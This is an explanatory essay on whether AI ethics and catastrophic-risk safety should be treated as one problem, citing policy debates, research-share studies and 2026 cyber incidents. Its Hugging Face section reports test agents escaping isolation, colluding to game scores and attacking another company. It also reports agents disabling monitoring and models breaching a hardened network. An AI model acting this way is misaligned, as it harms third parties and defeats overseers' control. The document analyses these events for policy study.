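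People can learn things from present harms that they cannot learn from tests. The health-software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis that seemed accurate when the company validated it. In hospitals, it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs turned out to be whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so the tool was using the diagnosis it was supposed to predict. Engineers can correct a fault like that once they know about it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor add that "AI psychosis" and other effects of flattering chatbots surprised most observers, while the election manipulation that many people had predicted did not happen.

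But chatbots harmed some users before everyone else could learn from the surprise, and a large enough harm would be unacceptable whatever people learned from it. Harms that are already happening can also be hard to measure. Investigators can usually trace a car crash to a faulty product, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out, whereas researchers still dispute what social media feeds have done to society after years of use. An applicant whom a hiring tool wrongly rejects may never find out. The epistemic argument is therefore strongest for harms that can be traced to a particular system, and some of the present harms that trouble critics most, such as the erosion of trust, are almost impossible to trace.

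### The political argument

El Louadi, drawing on the writers Meredith Whittaker and Shoshana Zuboff, thinks that fear of superintelligence distracts the public from the growing power of a few companies. On this account, the largest firms escape competition and privacy law by presenting themselves as the only credible guardians of safety, while the public learns to accept present harms as necessary to avert an apocalypse. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their colleagues, who wrote "Stochastic Parrots", similarly argue that talk of "powerful digital minds" makes products look more capable than they are and shifts blame for what they do from the builders to the machines.

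A warning can be true even if the person giving it profits from it, so the profit doesn't tell us how large the risk is. It could still explain which rules governments adopt, but the evidence for that is mixed. Some companies opposed California's AI safety bill in 2024. In a second essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, published in May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan say that limits on what developers may release mainly burden AI companies. Spending on society's resilience, which they prefer, costs those companies nothing, so by that measure the sceptics' policy is less of a burden on developers.

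Some developers do ask for regulation. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wants governments to place some binding rules on AI companies, but to intervene as "surgically" as possible, because rules can destroy economic value or coerce people who doubt the risks and may be right. The text is consistent with both honest caution and a bid for light rules.

Companies can also steer policy without mentioning catastrophe. In *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) examined 35 official statements from African governments and the African Union, along with national AI strategies. Every government presented AI as a route to development. When officials discussed risk, they overwhelmingly meant disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and jobs. Iluobe and Selvan attribute the limited attention to safety partly to large technology firms' influence on policy agendas and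 to incentives that favour adoption. These countries mostly buy advanced AI rather than build it, so they are a poor guide to policymaking in the United States or the European Union, but their case shows that companies can benefit as easily from optimism about AI as from fear of it.

A narrower version of the argument holds whether people call for licensing out of fear or greed. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that if a government requires a licence to build powerful models, firms that can afford the paperwork gain an advantage over those that cannot, and the market becomes more concentrated. Whether concern about catastrophe takes attention away from present harms is a separate, empirical question.

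### AI as normal technology

In a 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor support the sceptical position with a theory of how AI changes society. They call AI a "normal" technology because they think people can keep control of it with familiar tools and its largest effects will take decades. Those effects need not be minor, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. Researchers may invent a method quickly, but companies have to turn it into products, and customers have to change how they work. Electricity did little for factories' productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station. The gains came when owners rearranged whole factories around production lines. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults were using generative AI, but it took up only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

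The same slowness is supposed to protect people from misaligned AI. Organisations give a system important decisions only after it has done well at less important ones. Suppose someone tells a robot to fetch paperclips from the shop as quickly as possible, and it ignores traffic laws or steals the paperclips. Its owner would switch it off long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception by AI models as an engineering problem that developers can work on with AI's help. They exclude military AI from their analysis.

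If they are right, entrenched discrimination, job losses in particular occupations, inequality, mass surveillance and damage to the press and democracy become "far more important" than the catastrophic risks, because these harms arise when people and organisations use AI to advance their own interests. A breakthrough in controlling superintelligence would not prevent them, and some precautions against superintelligence would make them worse by concentrating power.

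Some proponents of this view accept that misuse could be catastrophic, but want most of the defences to lie outside the model. In a phishing attack, for example, a criminal sends an employee a convincing email to steal a password. The model that drafts the email has no way to distinguish a fraudster from a marketing department. Refusing every such request would keep it from helping criminals but make it useless. Email filters, secure browsers and trained staff can stop the attack whoever wrote the message.

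### Resilience and nonproliferation

The American journalist Derek Thompson agreed with much of this. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), he called the 2025 essay one of the best and wisest pieces of writing about AI. Three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared, American growth was average, unemployment was under 5 per cent, and employment and wages were rising even for radiologists, whose jobs had seemed vulnerable. Thompson disagreed with Narayanan and Kapoor about AI's dangers. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, he thinks that AI develops harmful abilities that even its makers do not foresee, and that this justifies "extraordinary" regulations to keep some products off the market.

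Kapoor and Narayanan replied with three marks of an extraordinary intervention:

- It is precautionary, restricting activity because of harms that people expect rather than harms that have occurred.
- It limits the freedom of people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose tool a criminal might misuse.
- It bypasses normal lawmaking, for example through an emergency declaration or an executive order.

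An intervention can be extraordinary without having all three features, but the more of them it has, the stronger the justification it needs. An emergency order that forbade a company to release a model because strangers might misuse it would have all three.

Kapoor and Narayanan's practical objection is that nonproliferation measures would delay the spread of AI only briefly. Nuclear nonproliferation was at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get, and AI has no equivalent. The core methods are public, foreign governments can match the leading models within months, and anyone can download open-weight models that trail the best by a few months at most. To delay the spread longer, a government would have to restrict open-weight models and paid access to closed ones, and then license new releases. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that the demands would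 stop there. The US government once imposed export controls on encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. It later gave up the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

They do not dismiss short delays, since testing before release, if done well, could give defenders time to prepare. But they oppose treating restriction as the main defence. In 2025 they had also argued that a market with few models is fragile, because attackers who find a flaw in one model can exploit it in every product built on that model, as the writers of computer worms did with Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

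Kapoor and Narayanan use cybersecurity as their model of resilience. Early internet worms did billions of dollars of damage, and teenagers brought down leading shopping sites and search engines. Companies responded by paying outsiders to report flaws, makers of browsers and operating systems strengthened their products, and engineers automated their testing and patched faster. Governments did not ration computers. Fuzzers, which feed a program strange inputs until something breaks, have long found flaws on a scale no human could match. Anyone may download them, but they helped defenders most, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems. For AI, Kapoor and Narayanan want the same kind of help to reach schools, hospitals, power grids and small public bodies that cannot protect themselves.

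In biosecurity, resilience means making it harder to get from reading about a pathogen to possessing one. An attacker needs materials, specialised equipment and skills that are hard to learn from a text. Suppliers can screen orders for synthetic biology products, governments can track dangerous materials, and trusted experts can try to make dangerous compounds with AI's help to find where these checks fail. These measures work equally well against attackers who don't use a chatbot.

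Politics is the weak point of resilience, which needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government is bad at this and has done little. The executive branch can restrict a few AI companies quickly and on its own, so a crude restriction may protect people better than a wiser policy that governments don't carry out, at least for the few months the restriction lasts.

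### Speed and emergent abilities

Past technologies also did not help build their successors nearly this fast. Thompson writes that cars changed the world but did not turn themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses. Thompson cites Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who put the chance of AI reaching recursive self-improvement by 2028 at 60 per cent.

Narayanan and Kapoor's usual answer to such forecasts is that a better model still has to pass through slow-moving organisations before it changes much. This answer works for jobs and growth but not for crime because, as they wrote in 2026, an attacker does not have to wait for an organisation to adopt anything. Their case on misuse therefore depends entirely on whether defenders can adapt as fast as models improve, and the history of electricity has no bearing on that.

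In *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, Schneier gives another reason to think AI is unlike earlier tools. Many virus researchers know how to create a bioweapon, and any doctor could describe an untraceable poison. Schneier thinks murderous doctors are rare because the long training that teaches people such skills also gives them a moral code. AI can supply the ability without the training. But Schneier expects developers' guardrails to fail in the long term as small open models spread. Someone can therefore believe that AI's dangers are unlike those of earlier tools and still doubt that nonproliferation will work.

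The biosecurity plan has the same weakness. Practical skill is one of the barriers that Kapoor and Narayanan rely on, and a model that could guide a novice through failed experiments would lower it. The plan would then depend more on screening and control of materials. A sympathetic writer in Prospect objects to the word "normal" because it implies that AI behaves in understandable ways, and cites a glitch that affected most answers from Elon Musk's chatbot Grok for about a day.

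### AI-assisted attacks in Britain

On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that use AI. Johnson (2026) explains in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* that attackers are combining cheap open models, or illegally resold access to closed ones, with software that security testers use to probe networks. This lets them try all of a target's internet-facing systems in quick succession. In one attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, an agent with only rudimentary instructions found and exploited a flaw within 90 minutes. None of the weaknesses the NCSC had seen attackers exploit was new, and its officials wrote that good practice could prevent "nearly everything" they had seen.

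This fits the case for resilience, because the remedies are ordinary and work whether or not the attacker uses AI. Keeping the newest closed models from the public would have done little against people using cheap open ones. The routes of attack are also familiar. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* reports annual NCSC figures in which 88 per cent of incidents at large organisations began through phishing, misuse of valid accounts, or the exploitation of public-facing applications or remote services.

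But these organisations could have closed the gaps years ago and did not. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, blamed decades of "doing tech on the cheap", according to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*. Expertise is also scarce. TechRadar's *'We are too busy currently'* relays a Reuters report that businesses' requests for help have overwhelmed cybersecurity firms, and links recent outages to updates that organisations had rushed out to stay ahead of AI-assisted attackers. The NCSC's sample may also make defenders look more capable than they are, because today's attack software is noisy and easy to detect. The agency warned that later versions may be stealthier, as Martin reported in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (2026). One of its technology chiefs expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term.

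The Department for Work and Pensions, which pays British benefits, showed partial resilience to an attack that month. The attack disrupted some online services, but benefit and pension payments continued as normal. The prime minister said that AI tools appeared to have enabled the attack, but IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports that the investigation is unfinished.

A week after the NCSC's finding, the government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a more worrying result. It had built a simulated company network with strong protections and no planted route in, and told AI models to take control of the research section. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2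 Astra took about 15 hours and cost $168.

The test was easier than a real attack because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security staff were watching the network, and a configuration mistake let the models reach protected systems sooner than intended. The NCSC's Peter Haigh said the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation. He still thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks unaided.

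Haigh also cited AISI's estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by four to six months, and expects the open models to have comparable attack skills during 2027. That lag is close to what Kapoor and Narayanan assumed when they wrote that nonproliferation gains only months. It leaves hospitals and councils very little time to repair weaknesses they have tolerated for decades. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* notes that only the urgency was new in Haigh's advice to them, which included fixing vulnerabilities within hours rather than days.

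### Sceptical forecasts after 2026

El Louadi's argument has held up worse than the other sceptics' arguments. In November 2025 El Louadi wrote that AI progress was smooth, depended entirely on resources under human control, and was yielding less for each dollar. For the last claim, El Louadi cited annual gains on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, which had fallen from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. This was weak evidence even then, because gains on any test must shrink as scores near the maximum. METR has since estimated a largely AI-driven speed-up, which is the acceleration that El Louadi found no sign of, though it is still some way from the runaway process that El Louadi called unobserved.

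Narayanan and Kapoor were more careful, and their economic forecast looked sound when Thompson reviewed it in May. Their 2025 view of cybersecurity now looks less sound. They wrote that automated tools for finding vulnerabilities tend to favour defenders, and that human slowness matters in few real-world tasks. By May 2026 they accepted that AI might upset the balance between attack and defence, and in November the NCSC identified speed and persistence as what had changed.

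They also made two testable predictions: that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting events such as elections, and that it would not do so at persuading people to act against their own interests. Language models have since overtaken the median member of the public at forecasting, and the Forecasting Research Institute has projected that they will match the best human forecasters by mid-2027. Parity would still be consistent with the first prediction, but barely. On persuasion, GPT-4 beat human opponents in most one-to-one debates in a 2025 experiment when it had personal information about the other person. However, people gave up nothing by changing their minds in these debates, so the experiment does not test the second prediction.

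The events of 2026 cast most doubt on the idea that organisations will catch reckless systems in low-stakes settings before trusting them with higher-stakes work. OpenAI was still testing the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July. The test exposed their behaviour, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, but only after the agents had attacked another company.

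## The case for treating the two as one problem

Some researchers think it is a mistake to choose between the two agendas, and they give three reasons, each of which could hold without the others. Small harms from ordinary AI systems may add up to a catastrophe. Small and large failures may have the same causes, so that preventing one helps to prevent the other. And people who disagree about which risk matters more may still want the same rules.

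### Accumulative risk

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two routes to an existential catastrophe. On the "decisive" route, which is the usual story, one superintelligent system pursues a goal its makers did not intend, gains control of computers, factories and power supplies, and overwhelms every attempt to stop it. On the "accumulative" route, many less capable systems each do limited damage to markets, elections, computer networks or public trust. The damage gradually weakens society until a shock it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, where each greenhouse gas emission seems minor. A weaker version of the accumulative hypothesis predicts a catastrophe that is not existential.

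The argument depends on feedback, in which one harm makes the next one worse. For example, a government watches its citizens more closely, they resist, and it responds with still more surveillance. Without such feedback, even a million unfair rejections by hiring tools would not bring down a civilisation, though they would be a serious injustice.

Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with a story set in 2040, the "perfect storm MISTER", which stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and eroded trust, economic destabilisation and rights infringement. After years of these harms, an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and people who no longer trust any source of news cannot agree on what is happening. Governments are too busy at home to help each other, regional conflicts grow into wars, and civilisation may never recover. The table lists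 the evidence for each link.

| Link | What the story needs | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Reasoned public debate becomes nearly impossible | Partial: chatbots can out-argue people in experiments, but nobody has shown damage on this scale |
| Surveillance | People censor themselves and lose trust in institutions | Partial: researchers have documented self-censorship, and Greek and Polish authorities have faced spyware scandals, but AI's share of the blame is unclear |
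| Economic destabilisation | Automation eliminates nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025 | Not observed: American unemployment was under 5% in spring 2026 |
| Insecurity | AI makes cyberattacks frequent and powerful | Good for frequency, weaker for power |
| Trigger | One attack blacks out three continents | None |
| Cascade | Each crisis sets off the next | By analogy: one failed power station can bring down much of a grid |
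| No recovery | Societies permanently lose the ability to rebuild | None |

The evidence gets thinner further down the table, and it is stronger for the individual harms than for the connections between them. For example, Britain's cybersecurity agency has documented a rise in AI-assisted attacks, but that does not show that manipulated voters would handle a blackout worse. Each added link also makes the whole chain less likely. If each of the seven links had a 50 per cent chance of occurring given the ones before it, the probability of the whole chain would be below 1 per cent. At 90 per cent each, it would be about 48 per cent. Neither figure is an estimate of accumulative risk, because nobody has measured any of these chances and other chains could lead to a similar collapse.

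Many civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity, but Kasirzadeh argues that they were far less connected than today's societies. She cites Covid-19, which grew from a local outbreak into a worldwide crisis of health, trade and daily life. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread quickly, but because societies recovered, it gives little support to the claim that such a shock could cause permanent collapse.

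### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower route to catastrophe that doesn't require a blackout, a deliberate plan or an AI system seizing power. Economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers. If AI takes over most work and much decision-making, that dependence weakens, and people's votes and consumer choices have less influence. Losing influence in one area then causes losses in another, for example when companies that no longer need workers spend their profits on changing the law.

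The economic part of the argument can be measured. Kulveit and colleagues note that American workers' share of national income has stayed near 60 per cent and that consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP. People therefore still earn and spend most of the money, and the loss of economic influence has not begun on a national scale.

There is some evidence of an earlier link, in which individuals hand their own judgement to AI, though this is still far from people losing control of a government. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) is the first systematic large-scale study of disempowerment in real conversations with AI assistants. The researchers found assistants writing complete scripts for personal decisions that depended on the user's values. Some users seemed to follow these scripts word for word, and some treated the assistant as an authority. Conversations with the potential to disempower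 became more common over time in the user feedback data, though the researchers could not say why.

The later links rest on theory and simulation. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) models institutions that keep reacting to visible crises and neglect slower problems. In the simulation, people's capacity to govern fell past the point of recovery within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with common safeguards. Sahoo chose the parameters that produced these figures, so they illustrate the theory but don't support it.

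Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish H, the influence people have at a given moment on a scale from 0 to 1, from Q, the probability that people will keep their influence or win it back once a hazardous process has begun. The chance of permanent disempowerment is 1 − Q. Even a large fall in H does not by itself show that Q is low, because voters may notice the loss and take their influence back.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, similarly criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues for describing feedback loops that only make things worse and societies that decline towards disaster without serious opposition. Historically, people have organised against new technologies, and governments have changed course. The lawsuits that American states have brought against OpenAI are an example of such resistance. Jedlička also thinks that the mere expectation of very powerful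 AI could cause upheaval, much as a rumour can start a run on a sound bank. Conflict could therefore stop the decline or cause a different disaster. Kasirzadeh does allow for partial recoveries, but assumes that society gets worse at correcting itself as the damage builds up.

Critics say the theory of accumulative risk is hard to refute because any bad news can be made to fit it. Kasirzadeh answers that the complexity of the risk is a reason to monitor it more closely, and proposes that agencies in different sectors look for warning signs and share their data, as financial regulators do, while researchers test the theory with simulations. This answer is incomplete because Kasirzadeh does not say how much damage would make the danger critical. The disempowerment hypothesis is easier to test. If AI did most economically useful work for a decade and people's share of income and political influence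 held steady, that would be strong evidence against it.

### Flawed measures of success

The argument that the two problems share causes has few steps. Developers often cannot state exactly what they want from a system, so they train it to do well on something they can measure, such as user ratings or test scores. Training then improves the score even where a better score means a worse result. For example, people tend to rate agreeable answers highly, so a chatbot trained on ratings may learn to agree with a user who is planning suicide. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a set of tests of whether AI assistants support people's control over their own lives, starts from the view that thumbs-up ratings are not enough to ensure safety or benefit. Kulveit and colleagues extend the concern to whole institutions, drawing on Christiano's warning that society may get what it can measure instead of what it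 wants.

Both problems also arise partly because developers cannot easily see how a model reaches its answers. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that watching a model's behaviour may not be enough to detect deception or some kinds of discrimination. A hiring model could produce balanced results in a test while relying on applicants' race, and a more capable model could behave well in a test while hiding its aims. Interpretability research, which studies the computations inside a model, could help with both.

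Critch and Krueger (2020) also saw present-day problems as useful practice for existential ones, but they warned in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* that a method that works on today's systems and fails on more capable ones may give people a false sense of security. Even if the two kinds of problem have similar causes, the same method may not solve both, and researchers are still testing how well alignment training generalizes to new situations.

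Some risks share no technical cause. A model that helps a terrorist make a weapon may be doing what its user asked, and a company that trains a model on artists' work without permission may have a model that works as intended. Kasirzadeh accepts that the decisive and accumulative routes work differently, and wants central, international control over the most advanced development for the first and a network of sector regulators for the second. Harding and Kirk-Giannini do not need a shared mechanism, because they define the field by its aim of reducing harm. Both replies are reasonable, but making them means conceding that the claim about shared causes covers only part of each agenda.

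### The Hugging Face break-in

The largest known case of AI agents pursuing a flawed measure began in early July 2026, when OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of them on cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from each other and from the internet. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

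Many of the agents had tasks that were accidentally impossible. They worked together on ways to get a passing score, and the attack grew out of that effort. The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test would score them, rather than to steal the answers. Agents joined the attack although they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. They were also worried about a check that the scoring did not include. The investigators had access to over a thousand transcripts, but had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

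This supports the claim about shared causes. The agents pursued a score in a way their developer did not want, just as a flattering chatbot pursues approval in a way its developer does not want. Unlike the chatbot, the agents could plan, cooperate and break into another company's computers.

People who worry about loss of control saw the attack as a warning. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that OpenAI itself called it a "warning shot" and said that without proper safeguards, AI agents can now get around technical controls and take dangerous actions that no human directed. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators gave a personal view that it might be the last such warning. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes an interview in which Hugging Face's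 chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the attack "very weird and unprecedented".

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November and described the same events as a company's failure to take care. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, removed their protections for testing, put them in a flawed environment and missed signs of escape in the preceding weeks. OpenAI has said that it learned of the attack from Hugging Face, days after losing control of the agents.

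The state claims that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices and engaged in unfair business conduct. It also claims that the company's testing is a public nuisance, which in California means a harm that affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* explains that OpenAI had itself told the state of more than 80 occasions when it lost control of agents during testing. These were not necessarily cyberattacks. No court has ruled on the claims. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the lawsuit singles out one company over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

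California wants penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the two named defendants would owe a total of $400,000, roughly what METR estimates it used in AI credits to investigate the attack. A court could count violations very differently. The state's other demands probably matter more. *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from risky practices.

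The two accounts of the attack are compatible. Bonta's case depends on the models being dangerous, and the complaint alleges that OpenAI knew they often take deceptive and destructive actions. Bonta also cites OpenAI's reports that internal agents could disable monitoring and that more capable models are harder to supervise, which people worried about loss of control would cite too. OpenAI's warning concerns agents without proper safeguards, and a company decides which safeguards to use. The accounts differ more over the remedy. A better-isolated test and staff who watch it may satisfy someone who sees only negligence, but someone who fears loss of control will expect more capable agents to get past those as well.

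### Agreement without shared reasons

People can act without settling that dispute. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) borrow from constitutional law the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which parties agree on a practical measure but leave open the argument about its justification. They recommend this approach when the argument is unlikely to end soon and the practical problem is urgent, and cite the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as an example.

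For AI they suggest four areas: norms for publishing research that others could misuse, rules for military AI, protection of public debate from disinformation, and protection of citizens from manipulation by unaccountable authorities. In the last area, one person may worry about companies that track and steer their users today, while another may fear that a future government will use the same tools to make its values permanent. Both can support a law that makes such tools transparent and holds their operators accountable.

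Stix and Maas think that a united community has more influence. Nanotechnologists quarrelled in public in the early 2000s and, in Stix and Maas's view, missed a chance to shape policy. Biologists had done better at the Asilomar conference of 1975, where they set shared standards for research on recombinant DNA. Scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missiles also kept to a few concrete goals and helped to bring about the treaty of 1972. But three chosen cases cannot show that unity caused these outcomes, and people in AI have struggled to unite. For example, the "Stochastic Parrots" authors rejected the 2023 pause letter even though they agreed with some of its proposals.

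The courts provide a more encouraging example, because a judge can rule on either kind of harm without weighing the risk of extinction against the risk of suicide. Before California sued over the break-in, at least eight states had sued OpenAI over its chatbot, alleging that it encouraged paranoia and coached people to kill themselves. In June the Florida Attorney General's Office asked a court to end "a dangerous public nuisance", and California later applied the same legal idea to the testing of AI agents.

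Both sides could also support independent investigation of serious incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes proposals for outsiders to establish which safeguards were active, whether the agents colluded or deceived anyone, and whether particular training had reinforced the behaviour. People who fear a takeover need to know about any collusion, while knowing which safeguards were active would help those who want to hold companies responsible. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* reports that a coalition of attorneys general had also demanded transparency from the company in August.

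Stix and Maas acknowledge the limits of such agreements, which are stopgaps and can break down when circumstances change because the parties never worked out where their agreement ends. Agreeing too early may also cut short a discussion that would have led both sides to a better policy. The worst outcome is agreement on a principle so vague that nobody has to do anything. "Resilience" could become such a principle. Narayanan and Kapoor want more of it, and OpenAI's leaders also praise it when they argue for making AI widely available. Endorsing resilience commits neither side to anything until someone decides, for instance, who will pay to secure a hospital's computers.

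### Whether a broad definition blurs priorities

Harding and Kirk-Giannini define AI safety research as any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI. The definition matters, they argue, because the boundaries of a field affect who gets funding and whom politicians consult. Under their definition, researchers on bias, privacy and economic harm would join researchers on catastrophe in political discussions of AI safety. Critics fear that if the field covers everything from biased hiring to extinction, the worst dangers will receive too little attention.

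They deny that their definition is too broad to mean anything. It excludes work on who may legitimately hold power, on justice for people whom AI has already harmed, and on using AI to improve human life, except where that work also aims to reduce harm. They also think that a definition should not set priorities, and that funders and governments should judge each project on its merits, including how much harm it would prevent.

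A funder who accepts the definition will still find it hard to judge projects on their merits, because it provides no common unit for comparing an audit for bias with a test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon. But under the definition, the funder can't reject the audit simply because the harm is not catastrophic.

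## How much of the research is about catastrophe

Catastrophe is prominent in plans for managing the most advanced models, but few papers at academic conferences are mainly about it. People who argue over which agenda deserves more attention often assume that catastrophe already gets most of it. Several groups of researchers have checked this by counting papers, and their results depend on which papers they count and what they call safety. Research on AI systems in actual use is scarce almost everywhere, even among researchers whose main interest is fairness.

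### Papers from companies and universities

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Strauss, Moure and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. Each had an author at one of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and Washington). The researchers kept the papers whose titles or abstracts contained words such as "safety", "bias" and "privacy", which were about half the total. They then used a language model to select the papers about safety or reliability, which left 1,178, and to sort those into eight categories.

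Strauss and colleagues divided credit for each paper among institutions in proportion to their share of its authors. By this count, safety and reliability made up about 16 per cent of the companies' papers and 12 per cent of the universities'. The companies published mostly on testing and alignment, while research on ethics and bias now came almost entirely from universities. Company papers were also cited more, with about 120,000 citations for 1,527 papers on generative AI, compared with 79,000 for the universities' 3,578.

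Strauss and colleagues then searched the whole collection for keywords linked to eight settings and problems that they considered high-risk once a system is in use. The table shows the adjusted number of papers and the share that also counted as safety research.

| Topic | University papers | Company papers | Share that is safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 26% |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 38% |
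| Accuracy, including invented facts | 28 | 24 | 55% |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 18% |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 | 7 | 85% |
| Behaviour, such as flattery and persuasion | 16 | 6 | 38% |
| Advertising, marketing and hiring | 16 | 5 | 28% |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 94% |

Together, these topics made up 6 per cent of the universities' papers and 4 per cent of the companies'. None of the 22 papers on behaviour dealt with addiction or with users who form relationships with chatbots, although families were already suing over both. In a survey by Saeri and colleagues, specialists named finance as one of the sectors most vulnerable to AI risks, but only about eight of the 45 finance papers were safety research.

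The 4 and 6 per cent are shares of all papers on generative AI, including those on making models faster or cheaper, not shares of safety research. Applying the last column of the table to the number of papers gives about 114 safety papers on the eight topics, or roughly a sixth of these institutions' safety research if no paper matched two topics. That is still a low share for a list that includes medicine, finance and misinformation.

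Keyword searches also miss relevant work. Strauss and colleagues' medical terms are "hospital", "clinician" and "health insurance", so the search could easily miss a study of patients who follow a chatbot's advice. No term on their lists refers to suicide or self-harm. Privacy and most research on bias fall outside the eight topics. The search can also include irrelevant work, since a paper on forecasting share prices would count as finance even if it had nothing to do with risk.

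The study is even weaker evidence about catastrophe, because Strauss and colleagues did not measure how much research concerns it. They separate research on models before deployment from research on systems in use, and their category for pre-deployment alignment includes making a model "functional, helpful, and harmless" for its users. That category covers both teaching a chatbot to follow instructions and research on models that seek power. It also includes several papers on flattery, a fault that has harmed users of today's chatbots. A company could therefore do all its safety research before release without studying catastrophic risk. The study does show that researchers examine models in the laboratory much more often than they examine what happens once people use them.

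### Conference papers

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), by Roytburg and Miller, found similar numbers of safety and ethics papers at academic conferences. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, and had a language model discard papers that were not mainly about either subject. Of the 6,442 that remained, 2,874 contained only safety terms, 2,959 only ethics terms, and 609 both.

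Roytburg and Miller found that, among researchers with at least two papers in the collection, 83.1 per cent of collaborations were between people in the same camp. But 51 per cent of these researchers had used both camps' vocabularies in their work.

Roytburg and Miller also describe the links between the camps as fragile. In their abstract, they attribute more than 85 per cent of the bridging connections to just 5 per cent of papers. In their detailed results, the best-connected 5 per cent of authors lie on 88.1 per cent of the shortest co-authorship chains between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher. But when they shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random among the authors, the figure was still 86.4 per cent. A few prolific people hold most co-authorship networks together, so this result is only slight evidence that the links between these two fields are unusually fragile.

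The distance between the camps is also modest. A chain of five or fewer collaborations connects 16.9 per cent of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with the 21.5 per cent Roytburg and Miller would expect by chance. The figure for pairs of ethics researchers is 15 per cent, slightly lower than for the mixed pairs.

The even split in papers depends on a broad definition of safety. Roytburg and Miller's safety terms include "testing", "validation" and "explainability", so a method for keeping an image classifier accurate on blurred photographs could qualify. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used a much narrower definition taken from the policies of leading developers. It covers research on misalignment, misuse, loss of control, weapons and catastrophic risk in highly capable systems. Among papers that appeared in both collections, only 27 per cent of those Roytburg and Miller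 had labelled safety met the narrower definition, while 81 per cent of those they had labelled ethics kept that label.

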